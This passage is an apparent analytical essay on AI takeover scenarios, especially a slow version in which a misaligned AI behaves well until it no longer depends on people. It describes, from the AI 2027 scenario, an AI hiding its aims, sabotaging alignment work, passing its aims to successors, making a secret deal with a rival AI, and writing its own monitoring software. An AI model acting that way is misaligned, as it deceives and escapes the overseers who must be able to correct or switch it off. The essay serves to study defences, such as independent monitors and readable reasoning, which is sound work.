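The proof also counts against Byrnes's claim that language models will remain ordinary research tools, like a search engine. If they can do that much in mathematics, they might find the new algorithm in his scenario themselves. He doubts this, but says it wouldn't matter much to his argument, because the danger he worries about begins after the discovery.

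Byrnes argues that the new AI couldn't stay at a moderate level for long, and he challenges sceptics to name an obstacle that would slow it down. The obstacle would have to allow impressive work but prevent superintelligence despite hundreds of person-years of research. Laboratory experiments and robot production don't meet this condition, since they limit what an AI can do in the world more than how clever it is. The need to test ideas by training models might meet it, if later gains required much larger training runs than Byrnes expects.

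### An AI that can afford to wait

All three scenarios have a slower version, in which an AI behaves well while people build the chips and robots it needs, and acts against people only when it no longer depends on them. Byrnes mentions a version that takes a few decades, though he expects something faster. In *AI 2027*, Agent-5 could perhaps attempt a coup in December 2027, but it chooses not to because people could probably still switch it off. Its successor waits until 2030.

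This is the strongest reply to the objection from physical limits, since it accepts nearly all of those limits. The AI's human partners would do the building because it paid well.

But a long wait requires more to go right for the AI. The number of robots most recently doubled in six years. At that pace, it would take about 60 years to grow a thousandfold, compared with ten years if it doubled every year. Suppose people have a 10 per cent chance each year of discovering that an AI is misaligned. Its chance of staying hidden would be 81 per cent over two years, 35 per cent over ten and 0.2 per cent over 60. The real chance of discovery wouldn't be constant, since the AI might get better at hiding and its overseers better at looking, but the example shows why a hidden AI would benefit from robots multiplying quickly.

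The AI's aims would also have to persist after newer models replaced it. If a company released four models a year, the AI would have 40 successors in ten years. Each would have to share the original's hidden aims or agree to cooperate with it. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 learns how to give Agent-5 aims that suit Agent-4, a problem that human researchers haven't solved. The American and Chinese AIs then reach a secret deal. An AI that couldn't do these things would have a reason to act early, while it was weaker.

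Detecting Agent-4's sabotage might not be enough to stop it. OpenBrain's monitors catch the model when they find that adding random noise to it improves its work on some alignment tasks, as if it had been using part of its ability to sabotage them. The evidence isn't conclusive, a Chinese rival is two months behind, and a committee votes 6–4 to keep using the model. In the scenario's other ending, the committee chooses to slow down and people stay in control. A long wait therefore also requires people to keep relying on an AI after warning signs appear.

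More time would make such a decision easier to get right. Researchers could repeat suspicious tests, train a replacement and try it on less important work before switching. A company with a lead of several years could stop for six months without losing it. *AI 2027* also says that its story would be considerably more hopeful if AI systems still reasoned mostly in honest, readable text, because misalignment would be much easier to notice. Delaying neuralese would therefore give overseers more years of evidence they can read.

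Time also hurts defenders by making them less cautious. In *AI 2027*, trust in Agent-5 grows with every week without a betrayal, and officials come to feel that losing it would be like losing a best friend. An aligned AI would produce the same good record, so the record alone can't show whether Agent-5 is aligned. Patel reports that Kokotajlo and Erdil also disagreed about how much evidence the mostly good behaviour of current models provides about later models that greatly outnumber people.

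Defenders would gain more from a slow take-off if they stayed able to act on a warning. They could have people and older, separately trained models monitor the AI, rather than letting it write its own monitoring software as Agent-5 does. They could also keep power stations, chip factories and the armed forces able to work without the AI, and test this regularly. Switching it off would then be disruptive but possible, even after years of relying on it.
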